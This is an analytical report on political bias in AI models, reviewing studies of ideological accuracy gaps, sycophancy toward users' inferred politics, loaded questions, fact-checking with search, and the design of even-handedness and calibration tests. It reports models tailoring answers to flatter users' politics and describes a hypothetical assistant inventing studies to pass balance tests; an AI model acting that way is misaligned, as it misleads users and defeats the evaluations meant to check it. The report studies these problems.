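> It probably does a little, on average, though nearly all the experiments were on adults. Nobody has shown that it explains most of the rise in teenage depression.

This answer is only six words longer than the poor one, and it gives a verb, a rough size, a population and a reason for doubt. The assistant can add the ranking and the missing trial if the user asks for more. If it has room for only one qualification, it should choose the one that would most change what the user believes or does. It should put that qualification in the same sentence as the claim, so that anyone who quotes the claim is likely to include it.

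## Do assistants read evidence differently depending on its politics?

An assistant can express doubt carefully but doubt the wrong findings. If its mistakes favour one political side more often than the other, it has a directional error, and careful wording will only make that error more persuasive. Testing for directional error requires questions with known answers, some of which support the left's views and some the right's.

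### Predicting the results of economic research

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, built such a test from 10,490 causal results in leading economics and finance journals. For each result, a language model received a description of the setting, a treatment and an outcome, and had to predict whether the original paper had found an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or a mixed one.

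Most of these questions don't divide people politically. Supporters of free markets and supporters of government intervention would both expect an oil price shock to raise inflation, but they would disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Lee and colleagues asked four language models what each side would expect, took the majority answer, and found 1,056 results where the two sides' expectations differed. In 878 of these, the published result matched one side's expectation. It matched the pro-government side's in 507 cases (57.7%) and the pro-market side's in 371.

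The first of their two measures is the accuracy gap, which is a model's accuracy on the 507 pro-government results minus its accuracy on the 371 pro-market ones. The second looks only at mistakes:

error direction = 100 × (pro-government mistakes − pro-market mistakes) / all mistakes

A pro-government mistake is a wrong prediction that matches what supporters of intervention would expect. Some mistakes match neither side.

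Of the 20 models, 17 were more accurate on the pro-government results. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, did slightly better on the pro-market results. The average gap in favor of the pro-government results was 8.5 percentage points for the 13 closed models, which only their developers can download, and 14.2 points for the seven open ones.

| Model | Accuracy, pro-government results | Accuracy, pro-market results | Gap (points) | Error direction |
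|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| Grok 3-mini | 81.1% | 64.4% | +16.6 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |
| Average of closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3 |
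| Average of open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3 |

The gap was 20.2 points in healthcare and 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, but 1.0 in trade, where there were only 38 results. Rewording the instructions barely changed the average gap, and showing the models a worked example did not reliably remove it.

### How much of the gap is political?

An accuracy gap can appear even when a model's mistakes don't lean either way, because the test contains more pro-government results. Suppose a model gets 130 results wrong on each side. It is then right on 377 of the 507 pro-government results (74.4%) and 241 of the 371 pro-market ones (65.0%). That 9.4-point gap is slightly larger than the closed models' average. The closed models' average error direction was only +2.3, or about two more pro-government than pro-market mistakes per 100.

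We would expect this from a model that knows which way published results usually point and guesses that way when unsure. Among predictions that matched one side or the other, the models chose the pro-government answer 59.5% of the time, close to the true share of 57.7%. The open models' mistakes leaned more clearly, and for Qwen 3-8B and Grok 3-mini the lean is too large to dismiss. Opus 4.6's mistakes leaned towards the market by a similar margin, which deserves the same suspicion.

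The gap affects users whatever its cause. Someone who asks a typical model about a policy is more likely to get a wrong answer if the policy turned out as free-market economists expected than if it turned out the other way.

Lee and colleagues checked whether the pro-market results were harder to predict. They had GPT-5-mini rate the difficulty of each result from 1 to 5, then matched 352 results on each side by subject and difficulty. The average gap across all 20 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. But GPT-5-mini was one of the models in the test, and it was given the correct answers when it rated difficulty. Matching also doesn't rule out the guessing explanation, because the models' answers stayed the same and a model that guesses from the general pattern would still get more of the pro-market results wrong.

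The test also scores answers as if every published result were true, although many published findings fail to replicate. If journals favor studies in which government action works, some of the 507 results are false, and a model would lose points for correctly rejecting them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that selective publication may have skewed their benchmark.

Language models also classified results as political or not. The four used came from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families, which were all in the test too. Their instructions included the paper's title, which can reveal the result. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications, and one accepted 94% and the other 98%. These rates are reassuring, but the professors saw the models' classifications before giving their own view.

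The study is therefore good evidence that most of these models were less reliable on one side of economic disputes, but weaker evidence that political preference was the reason. The newest models it tested had the smallest gaps or slightly reversed ones, so current assistants may not have the same gap as GPT-4o.

### Changing only the names

Researchers can avoid deciding what is true by keeping the facts the same and changing who is involved. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios in which one country violates international law against another, then swapped the two countries' names. They gave 5,600 pairs of prompts to seven open models, and another language model scored from 0 to 15 how differently each pair of answers treated the two countries.

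All seven models were less consistent for pairs of countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, than for invented countries or pairs like France and Germany. The difference ranged from 0.5 to 2.1 points. For some models, much of it arose because they refused to analyse the scenario, or denied that it had happened, for only one of the two countries. The result shows that a model can judge identical facts differently because of a country's name, although these disputes don't follow the left–right divide.

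### When the evidence is vague or contradictory

A model's existing assumptions can influence its answer more when the evidence is unclear, as it often is for contested findings. Peters and colleagues studied this by testing how models report party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash a passage about what a party wanted. In other versions, they removed the passage, made it vague, or added a second passage that contradicted it.

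In the German test, the models' average score for faithful, neutral and well-calibrated answers was 97% with clear evidence. It fell to 86% with no evidence, 85% with vague evidence and 80% with contradictory evidence. When the passage was missing, GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position. Claude and Qwen usually said that the evidence was missing but often answered from memory anyway, and those answers were right 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen.

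Vague and contradictory evidence caused more trouble because the models' answers often included no mention of the problem. When two passages contradicted each other, GPT and Qwen frequently adopted the first and ignored the second, though only in the German test. An assistant that did this with two studies of the minimum wage would present a real dispute as settled, and its answer would depend on the order of its search results.

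The failures didn't consistently favour one side. When evidence was missing, Qwen scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the other German parties. All three models toned down some parties' language, especially the far-right AfD's. When the researchers hid the party names, the models toned down the AfD's language less, so the name itself probably had some influence.

A party can announce its position, but researchers have to infer findings from data, so the test doesn't show how models would treat conflicting studies. It is good evidence that models can convey false certainty when passages conflict, though language models did all the scoring and no humans checked it.

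### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

Sycophancy, or shifting an answer to suit the user, is another possible source of political error. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put survey questions to six models and varied only how the asker introduced themselves. They compared the answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans on the 500 questions that most divided the two parties.

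| Introduction | Questions on which the answer was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat…" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican…" | 14–43% |

The shift towards Republicans was eight times as large as the shift towards Democrats on the main measure, which compares whole distributions of answers. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because models that start close to Democrats have little room to move closer.

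Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models may be fitting their answers to an assumed asker even when the user gives no introduction. They asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on 30 of the most divisive questions. With no introduction, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a self-described progressive and 19% for a conservative. When asked to describe the asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their answers. Tests that find a left lean may therefore partly measure how models respond to people they take for left-leaning academics.

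This is plausible, but the evidence also fits other explanations. A left-leaning model may assume that everyone wants the left-leaning answer, in which case the lean causes its guess about the asker. Answers moved only slightly to the right when the asker was a retiree or an "ordinary American", about a fifteenth as much as for a conservative Republican. A model may also treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer, which would be closer to following instructions than to flattery.

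These were also mostly questions of opinion. If an assistant adjusts its tone or examples for a conservative, it may only be communicating well. But if it tells a conservative that police prevent many homicides and a progressive that they prevent few, it has misinformed at least one of them. The experiment is a reason to test for this kind of sycophancy on factual questions, but it can't show how common that sycophancy is.

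### Questions that assume the answer

Users can also reveal their views through a loaded question, which takes a disputed or false claim for granted. "Why did the minimum wage destroy so many jobs?" assumes large losses that most US studies haven't found. "Why do employers pretend that minimum wages can lead to job losses?" assumes that no losses are possible. An assistant that answers either question without correcting the assumption will confirm the user's mistake.

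Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested three models from 2024 with false claims about German parties. One question was whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency, which it did not. GPT-4o rejected the false claim in 38% of its answers, accepted it in 41% and gave an unclear reply in the rest. Of the two smaller models, Llama 3 rejected it in 21% of answers and Mistral in 10%.

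Lack of knowledge was only part of the reason GPT-4o failed to reject false claims in loaded questions. The researchers had also asked it about each position directly, three times in a form where the right answer was yes and three times where it was no. Even when GPT-4o got all six right, it consistently rejected the false version for only about 53% of the loaded questions. It also did much better on direct questions when the right answer was yes (90%) than when it was no (64%). The researchers compare this to people's tendency to avoid open disagreement in conversation.

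When GPT-4o knew a party's position well, it was most likely to correct false claims about the AfD and Die Linke, the parties furthest to the right and left. When it knew less about the position, it tended to reject false claims only for the AfD. This could be a bias against the AfD or a habit of challenging anything controversial, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Newer models may handle such questions better. The same method could easily be used to test how assistants treat research findings, with equally false assumptions from each side.

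### Does web search help?

An assistant that relies on good sources has less need to guess. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models' verdicts on over 6,000 political claims with those of PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that rates claims on a six-point scale. Models that answered from memory typically scored between 0.1 and 0.3, where 1 means perfect agreement in every category. Models designed to reason for longer did little better.

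Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and that of its smaller version by 0.35. But GPT-4o's answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim 46% of the time, so it was often finding the verdict it was scored against. Two Gemini models did worse with search and almost never cited a source.

When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles, the best model scored 0.90. Those summaries stated PolitiFact's verdict, so the result shows that models can find and copy a verdict from a source they are told to use. It is a much weaker test of whether they can weigh evidence. Questions such as whether social media harms teenagers have no agreed verdict to copy.

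Search can also introduce a political lean. The GPT models mostly cited sites with high reliability ratings and left-leaning audiences, even when DeVerna and colleagues left out PolitiFact. The researchers judged a site's lean by which party's supporters shared it on Twitter, so a left-leaning audience doesn't prove that its articles are slanted. But an assistant that reads only such sites may miss good objections elsewhere. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) found that the accuracy of chatbots designed to lean left or right depended partly on which websites they could search.

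Many people already use assistants as fact-checkers. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports about 1.6 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity on the social network X between February and September 2025. On 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, so a model can disagree with PolitiFact without being wrong. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and that the opposite was true of Perplexity. If each assistant slanted toward the party whose supporters used it more, both groups would tend to get answers they already liked.

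### Where could a political lean come from?

The most obvious possible cause of a political slant is the text that models learn from. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the public training data of three open models. Only about 5% of the documents in the first and largest stage of training took a clear political side, but among those, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the smaller datasets developers use later to turn a model into an assistant, there were between 4.5 and 6.3.

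Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated at 0.88 with the models' positions. Eight issues is a very small sample, and a correlation can't show how much a model would change if its developers balanced the data. The imbalance may also be larger than measured, because the classifier missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones when the researchers checked it against human labels.

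Developers then train models further on example conversations and on feedback about which answers are better, often using a reward model, a program that scores answers. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that three public reward models, trained on people's preferences, scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. Raters' politics could explain this. But Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using four sets of mostly scientific and everyday facts from which they had removed the few political examples. In 11 of 12 cases, these models still scored left-leaning statements higher on average.

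The experiment doesn't show that the truth leans left. The political statements were mostly opinions, which a language model had written in matching pairs. The lean also varied by subject, with the reward models preferring the left-leaning side on labour unions and the right-leaning side on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues tested whether true statements and left-leaning ones shared a writing style, and found that shared style explained little of the lean. The lean may also come from associations that the models picked up earlier in training.

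The lean in these reward models also tended to increase with size. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) later found in *Large Means Left* that larger models agreed more with left-leaning German parties. But a model can agree with a party without misreading evidence. In the test of economic results, the gap fell with size among Qwen models, from 20.3 points at 8 billion parameters to 15.0 at 32 billion.

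Lee and colleagues compared two Qwen models before and after their developer turned them into assistants. The gap grew from 9.9 to 20.3 points in one model and from 11.5 to 16.4 in the other. Both the text the models first learned from and the later training therefore seem to contribute to the gap, at least in these two cases.

Later training does not always have the same effect. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) studied a different bias by asking models to fact-check identical claims from people with different jobs. A published training recipe called Tülu 3 made one model slightly more suspicious of people in lower-status jobs, but Meta's own training of the same starting model did not. In another model trained with much the same recipe, the change appeared while the model was learning from example conversations, before it was trained on preferences between answers.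 The effect was under one percentage point, and none of seven commercial assistants doubted people in lower-status jobs more. Still, the result shows that parts of later training other than feedback from raters can introduce a bias.

A slant in the research literature is harder to rule out. If social scientists are more willing to publish results that suit the left, a model that was trained on their papers would share the slant. A test that uses the same papers as its answer key would count the slanted answers as correct. Better evidence would have to come from registered reports or large replications.

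Finally, if the facts on a given set of questions favour one side, an accurate assistant's answers will too. AlDahoul and Zaki mention earlier research in which assistants rated posts by Republicans as less accurate than posts by Democrats. The Republicans' posts may have been less accurate, or the assistants may have judged the posts by their authors' party. Showing an assistant the same post, attributed once to a Republican and once to a Democrat, would help to separate these explanations.

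Neither the facts nor a slanted literature can fully explain the gap in economics, because all 20 models got the same questions and their developers probably trained them on many of the same papers. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model in the study and had almost no gap, which suggests that more knowledge means less guessing. But Opus 4.6 was no more accurate than GPT-5.2 on average, and its mistakes leaned the other way. Developers' training choices are the most likely reason for that difference, but companies keep most of those choices secret, so outsiders can't tell which ones matter.

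## What do current tests of political bias measure?

Most tests of political bias measure how evenly an assistant treats the two sides. They seldom check whether its answers are true, although Lee and colleagues did so for economic findings. Developers have no official method to follow, so researchers and companies have invented their own. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, points out in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the Trump administration demanded AI "free from ideological bias" without explaining how to define or measure it.

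### Political questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass, a popular website, lists 62 propositions such as "The rich are too highly taxed". People agree or disagree with each one, with no neutral option, and the site plots their answers on a map with an economic and a social axis.

Language models often decline to choose an answer on multiple-choice tests of political bias, so researchers have to force a choice. In 2024 Paul Röttger and his colleagues found that models' answers changed depending on how researchers forced the choice, how they worded the propositions, and whether they let the models reply in their own words. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) adds that multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow slice of what people use an assistant for.

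Two studies of how AI models answer questions about the 2026 US midterms used different question formats and got very different results. Convovo, a research and design studio, asked two models about nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Princeton researchers had 160 people ask open questions in their own ChatGPT accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote.

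The format may not be the only reason, because Convovo used an interface for developers, which OpenAI says doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Counting recommendations would also have missed a slant that the Princeton researchers found. When ChatGPT could use its memory of a user's earlier conversations, its answers moved towards that user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, mainly through changes in emphasis.

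A single overall score can also hide extreme views on particular topics. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compared 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters. The models' average lean was small because their extreme views on different topics cancelled out.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 political issues, such as whether to reduce taxes, instead of using questionnaires. They classified about 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral and compared them with the positions of Swedish parties. Most of the models were usually near the middle, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender (*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, 2026). The middle depends on a country's parties, so the same texts might look left-wing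 in the United States.

These methods reveal little about accuracy, because most of the questions are about values. Even when a question has a factual side, the score doesn't reflect the reasons for an answer. On the Political Compass, for example, respondents rate their agreement with the claim that first-generation immigrants can never fully integrate. A model that disagreed because of data on immigrants' earnings and language skills would get the same score as one that disagreed without any data.

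### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares a model's answers to two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. One request might be about Democratic healthcare policies and the other about Republican ones. The test has 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. In some, the model has to write a persuasive essay, a story or a joke. In others, it has to identify research that supports a position or evaluate the evidence for it.

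Another language model, the grader, then scores three things. The first is even-handedness, meaning whether the tested model engages equally well with both requests, with similar depth and a similar "strength of evidence provided". Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low. The other two are whether an answer acknowledges opposing perspectives and whether the tested model refuses the request.

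Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often, in 46% of its answers, and Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%. The comparison isn't entirely fair to GPT-5 and Gemini, because Anthropic tested them without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The Claude models had one that told them to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

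The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic checked its scores against those of other models. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements and with Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. Chance alone could produce much of this agreement. The six models tested scored about 90% on average, and two graders who each approved 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The model graders clearly did better than that, but the human graders may have done only slightly better if they approved a similar share.

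The graders also applied the same instructions differently. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes approved a pair of answers in which one said only that the issue was complex, or in which one side got much better arguments and evidence. Claude marked such pairs as uneven.

Anthropic lists several other limits. The test mainly covers US politics, uses one answer to one short prompt, and weights every pair equally, regardless of how much the public cares about the topic. Other measures of bias might give quite different results.

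Claude's scores have since risen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for funny political stories and requests to persuade the user, so it isn't evidence that the model handles research better.

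Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. By October, Anthropic was reporting even-handedness scores of 99% for three models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). This machine-run news site also tested two Claude models on its own 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, using a judge from outside Anthropic, and the models passed 34 to 36 pairs. The result is encouraging but imprecise, because a model with a true pass rate of 92% would still pass all 36 about one time in twenty.

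When scores are this close to 100%, the test can still detect a model that gets worse, but it does little to distinguish the best ones. Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed, so its high scores on this measure are partly a sign that the training worked. Among other things, Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. That aim is sensible for questions about values, but when the evidence on a factual question favours one side, an accurate answer may sound partisan.

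### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI scores each answer separately. Its test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The five prompts on each topic range from angry liberal through neutral to angry conservative. On immigration, the angry liberal prompt is a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the angry conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". The neutral one is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

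A grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes:

- **User invalidation** means dismissing the user's view in political terms, for example by putting their words in scare quotes. Disagreeing about a fact doesn't count.
- **User escalation** means repeating and amplifying the political stance in the prompt.
- **Personal political expression** means presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
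- **Asymmetric coverage** means emphasising one perspective where several legitimate ones exist and the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer.
- **Political refusal** means declining to answer a political question without a good reason.

OpenAI's bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. A 30% reduction from those scores is only 0.03 or 0.04 points. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and worse on angry ones. Angry liberal prompts affected them more than angry conservative prompts.

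OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. But most responses aren't about politics. If politics came up about as often as Anthropic found in US conversations with Claude (5.75%), the rate among political responses would be at most about 0.17%. This is still very low, though it depends on the same grader and definition of bias.

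These results cover models from 2025 and exclude web search, which can add its own slant. Outside findings on OpenAI's models in 2026 are mixed. Chalmers University of Technology reports that GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced. The Stochastic Parrot, which repeated some of its prompts, found stronger evidence of uneven answers from GPT-6 Luna than from the one Claude pair it retested.

### How slanted do the answers look to Americans?

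The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed Americans pairs of answers without naming the models and asked which way the answers leaned. They collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people, or about 18 per person, according to Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025).

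People saw nearly all the models as leaning left. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they saw this lean in almost every model's answers to 18 of the 30 questions. Many Democrats agreed, so Republican suspicion of technology companies can't fully explain this. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

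When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and people saw less slant in them. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. Most of the topics involved trade-offs between values, where ambivalence is often appropriate, but on a factual question the same instruction could make a model express more uncertainty than the evidence warrants. The researchers recognise that people may see a slant in accurate information, and they treat perceived slant as only one of several useful measures.

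Developers can also change how slanted a model looks without making its answers more accurate. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, had a language model judge whether an answer would appeal more to liberal or conservative Americans. They then trained three small models with different rewards for liberal and conservative arguments. Increasing the reward for conservative arguments moved the models' answers to the right, even on topics left out of the training. A developer could use this method to bring a model to the exact centre of the scale, and its answers about research could be just as wrong as before.

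### One pair of prompts about guns and suicide

Suppose a test includes these two requests:

> What research backs up the claim that having a gun at home raises the risk of suicide?

> What research backs up the claim that having a gun at home does not raise the risk of suicide?

The evidence strongly favours the first claim. An accurate assistant would answer the first request by citing the Californian and Israeli studies. It would answer the second by saying that good studies point the other way, then give the sceptics' best arguments and explain why these don't account for the whole pattern.

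A dishonest assistant could describe three studies for each claim and invent the second three. A timid one could answer both requests by saying that the research is mixed. Judging by the published criteria, the likely results are:

| Pair of answers | Anthropic's paired prompts | OpenAI's five axes | Ratings by the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | May fail, because the evidence is stronger in one answer | Passes if the grader accepts that the evidence is one-sided | May look left-leaning |
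| Half invented | Probably passes | Probably passes | May look neutral |
| "The research is mixed" | Depends on the grader | Probably passes | Probably looks neutral |

The half-invented pair does well because its answers match in length, tone and apparent evidence, and none of the three methods checks whether the studies exist. A grader might notice an invented study, but it isn't told to look for one. If the requests were about whether rent control reduces the supply of housing, the accurate pair would have the same problem, except that it would look right-leaning.

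Anthropic's figures allow a rough check on how often accurate answers lose points. The test has nine types of task and 150 topics, so its 1,350 pairs of prompts probably include about 150 of each type. Two of the types ask about research or evidence, which makes roughly 300 pairs. A score of 98.3% means only about 23 pairs failed in the whole test. If the evidence is clearly one-sided on more than a few dozen of those 300 pairs, then either the grader accepts differences between answers that reflect the evidence, or the model is making the two sides look more equal than they are. Both would produce the same score, but Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders could find out which is happening by comparing the answers with the research.

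### The case for measuring engagement and tone

The developers have good reason to measure engagement and tone, because a grader can score them without ruling on disputed facts. To grade answers about the minimum wage for accuracy, a company would need an answer key, and Dube and Neumark would write different ones. A company that wrote keys for 150 political topics would also be deciding many disputes, and few people on either side would trust it to do so.

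Many political requests have no correct answer. If an assistant writes a moving speech for one user's party and a dull one for another's, it has treated the second user unfairly, whatever the facts are. Anthropic argues that a model fails to respect its users' independence if its arguments are more persuasive for one side or if it refuses to engage with some arguments. OpenAI also counts selective emphasis as bias. Automated graders can check for these problems across thousands of answers each time a company releases a model.

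This argument is convincing for speeches, essays and questions of value, but weaker for questions about research, where the grader can't avoid judging the facts. Requiring equally strong evidence for both claims about guns and suicide amounts to ruling that the evidence is equal. OpenAI's grader has to make a similar judgement about which viewpoints are legitimate. For requests about research, a better rule would be to require equal effort and courtesy in both answers, and to assess the strength of the evidence in a separate test of accuracy.

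## How could calibration be tested across political subjects?

A calibration test compares an assistant's confidence in a set of claims with how many of them turn out to be true. To find out whether the assistant treats the political sides alike, researchers have to run the test separately on claims that suit the left and claims that suit the right, because overconfidence in one group can cancel out underconfidence in the other when the results are combined.

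### The mathematics of calibration

An assistant is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence q:

P(claim is true | confidence = q) = q

Researchers rarely have enough claims to check every level, so they sort the claims into bins, such as 70–80%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its claims that are true. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these differences, weighted by the size of the bins:

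ECE = sum over bins of (claims in bin / all claims) × |share true − average confidence|

The Brier score needs no bins. It counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better on both measures. An assistant that gives 50% to everything always has a Brier score of 0.25.

A low ECE doesn't make an assistant's confidence useful. About half of SCORE's findings replicated, so an assistant that gave every one of them 50% would have an ECE near zero but wouldn't help users tell which to trust. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) reports a similar problem when language models rated texts for qualities such as politeness. Standard corrections cut the ECE, which was often above 0.40, to below 0.03, largely by moving every confidence score towards the same average.

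The Brier score penalises this, because it has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on the claims and is highest when half of them are true. Resolution is high when the assistant gives true claims more confidence than false ones. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the assistant's confidence and the share of claims at that confidence level that are true.

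### A gap that the overall score hides

Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 100 findings that suit the left and 100 that suit the right. When researchers check them, 88 of the first group and 72 of the second hold up. That is 160 of 200, or 80%, so the overall expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Yet the model is 8 points underconfident about findings that suit the left and 8 points overconfident about those that suit the right.

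The overall Brier score barely reflects the miscalibration. It is 0.16, and a model that had correctly said 88% and 72% would have scored 0.154. Comparing the two sides' scores is worse, because it wrongly suggests a large difference in quality. The scores are 0.112 for the left's findings and 0.208 for the right's, but miscalibration adds the same 0.0064 (0.08 squared) to each. The difference arises because an outcome that happens 72% of the time is harder to predict than one that happens 88% of the time.

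A better measure keeps the sign. For each side, take the share of findings that held up and subtract the average confidence, then subtract one side's result from the other's. Here that gives 8 − (−8), or 16 points. Its standard error, which shows how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 100) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 5 to 27 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but its true size could be modest or huge. Smaller tests would usually miss it:

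| Findings per side | Standard error (points) | Chance of detecting a 16-point gap | Chance of detecting an 8-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.1 | 30% | 11% |
| 50 | 7.8 | 53% | 17% |
| 100 | 5.5 | 82% | 30% |
| 400 | 2.8 | Over 99% | 81% |

These figures were calculated as if the findings were independent. If each side's 100 findings came from 20 papers, with five findings per paper, and outcomes in the same paper had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would rise to 8.2 points and the 16-point gap would no longer be statistically significant.

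Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor substitute in small samples because chance can only push it up. A perfectly calibrated model with 100 answers spread evenly over ten bins would show an ECE of roughly 10 points by chance alone.

### Choosing the answer key

Someone still has to decide which findings "held up", and anyone who distrusts those decisions will distrust the test's result. There are four obvious ways to decide.

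| Answer key | Could the model already know the answers? | Risk of political slant | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication outcomes | Yes, once they are public | Low for each result, but people choose which studies to repeat | Few politically divisive claims |
| Results not yet published | No, if the model answers first | Low, unless researchers leave out unwelcome results | Mostly new randomised trials |
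| Expert ratings | Often, since experts publish their views | High where most experts share one side's politics | Almost any subject |
| Systematic reviews | Usually | Moderate, since reviews inherit selective publication | Many disputed policies, such as gun laws |

Replications are the closest thing to an impartial test, but there are too few of them. Lee and colleagues found that about one economic result in ten divided supporters of markets from supporters of government. If that were also true of SCORE's 274 claims, only about 28 would be usable, or 14 per side. The model should also estimate how likely a particular replication is to succeed, not how likely the finding is to be true, because a true finding can fail a replication that has low power.

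Leakage is the other difficulty with testing on anything already public. If a model has read that a famous study failed to replicate, its low confidence in the study shows only that it remembers the news. Even a partial memory can greatly reduce the measured error. Suppose that, without any memory of the result, a model would give 60% to a claim that turned out true, for a squared error of 0.16. If a vague memory moves it halfway to certainty, to 80%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.04. This could distort a political test because newspapers may cover one side's failed studies more than the other's.

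Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends is not enough to measure leakage. They scored five leading models on questions that were all settled after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised any answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, because a model's information about the world is more current shortly after training than a year later. Measuring leakage therefore requires outside information. Researchers can look for a sudden jump in accuracy exactly at the cutoff date, or compare the model with a similar one whose training data ended too early to include the answers.

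Researchers can avoid the problem altogether by collecting the model's answers before the results are published. The model can then use web search, as it would with a real user. However, a trial's results may take years to come out, and by then the company may have replaced the model several times.

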